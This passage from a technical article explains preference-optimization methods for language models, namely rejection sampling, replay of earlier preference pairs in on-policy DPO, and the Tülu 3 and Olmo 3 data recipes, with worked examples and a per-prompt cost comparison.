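The ABC example shows why step 3 works. Suppose β = 1, the reward model is accurate and the algorithm may keep the same response more than once:

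| Response | Reward | Share of samples | Chance of keeping it | Share of kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 14% | 40% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 37% | 39% |
| C | 2 | 5% | 100% | 21% |

The last column matches the optimal policy, even though all the samples came from the reference policy. A very small β would keep only the highest-scoring responses, as best-of-N selection does, while a very large β would keep nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a larger β when the reward model is less reliable.

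"Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" reports that statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) consistently beat DPO trained on the old pairs, including in the judgement of human raters. But the policy had 770 million parameters and the reward model had 11 billion. The reward model may have added knowledge that the policy lacked, so the comparison with DPO doesn't measure the benefit of the new samples alone.

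RSO needs no new human labels, but it can only select from responses the model generates. If the reference policy gave C a probability of 0.1%, there would be a 94% chance that none of the 64 samples was C. In that case, a response from another model could be more useful than any amount of selection among those samples.

### Keeping earlier pairs in later rounds

The simplest on-policy DPO trains only on the latest batch, as in Kim and colleagues' theory, so it discards earlier labels that someone has already paid for. With replay, the trainer keeps each batch and trains on both old and new pairs, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for their reward models.

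Replay does not change DPO's target if the conditions for convergence hold, because a label for two texts stays valid however old it is. It can also reduce noise considerably. In the earlier calculation with 500 pairs per round, the policy's distance from the optimum levelled off at 0.047. If we instead combine all the batches and count each in proportion to its coverage of the optimal policy, the simplified formula gives:

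| Round | Total labels | Distance with the latest batch only | Distance with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.047 | 0.016 |

At first, replay hardly matters because the earliest pairs have such poor coverage. Later batches are all informative, so discarding them is wasteful.

Old pairs can still do harm if the model can't fit every preference, because some of its capacity goes to responses it no longer writes. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests this could be a problem in practice, at least with the IPO loss. A compromise would be to keep the old pairs but sample recent ones more often.

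Replay also requires keeping the original reference policy. If the latest policy becomes the new reference, training on the old labels repeats the same changes. In the ABC example, the first round of training with β = 1 would give C 21% of the probability. A second round on the same pairs, with the new policy as the reference, would give it 52%, which is the optimum for β = 0.5.

### Mixed recipes in released models

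The Allen Institute for AI combined several of these ideas in Tülu 3, which it released in 2024. The institute collected responses to each prompt from a varied pool of models, as in UltraFeedback. For some prompts, it also compared a response from Tülu 3's own supervised version with one from another model. GPT-4o rated the responses on four aspects, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and the best-rated response became the winner. The institute found that adding the model's own responses improved the average benchmark score.

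The institute used much the same recipe for its next model, OLMo 2. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, released in 2025, it used a simpler rule that made a response from Qwen3-32B the winner and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the loser, so no judge had to compare them. Labeling this way takes almost no work, but DPO may also learn differences in style between the two models that are unrelated to quality.

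### What each method costs

The table compares the costs per prompt, assuming one stored pair for each prompt and that its label is still usable:

| Method | New responses | New judgements | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or WPO on stored pairs | 0 | 0 | None |
| Exact importance weighting | 0 | 0 | Probabilities from the original models |
| SimpleMix with equal shares | 1 on average | 0.5 on average | None |
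| RSO | 64 | 0 from the original judge | A reward model to score and label responses |
| On-policy DPO, with or without replay | 2 per round | 1 per round | None |
| Tülu 3's recipe | About 4 | About 4 rated responses | Access to a pool of models |
| Olmo 3's rule | 2 | 0 | A strong and a weak model |

Whether RSO or on-policy DPO is cheaper depends on how much a judgement costs relative to a response. With 60,000 prompts, RSO generates 3.84 million responses and needs no new judgements from the original judge. Three rounds of on-policy DPO generate 360,000 responses and need 180,000 judgements. If we ignore the reward model's cost, RSO is cheaper whenever one judgement costs more than generating about 19 responses. That is likely with human labellers, but not necessarily when a small language model does the judging.
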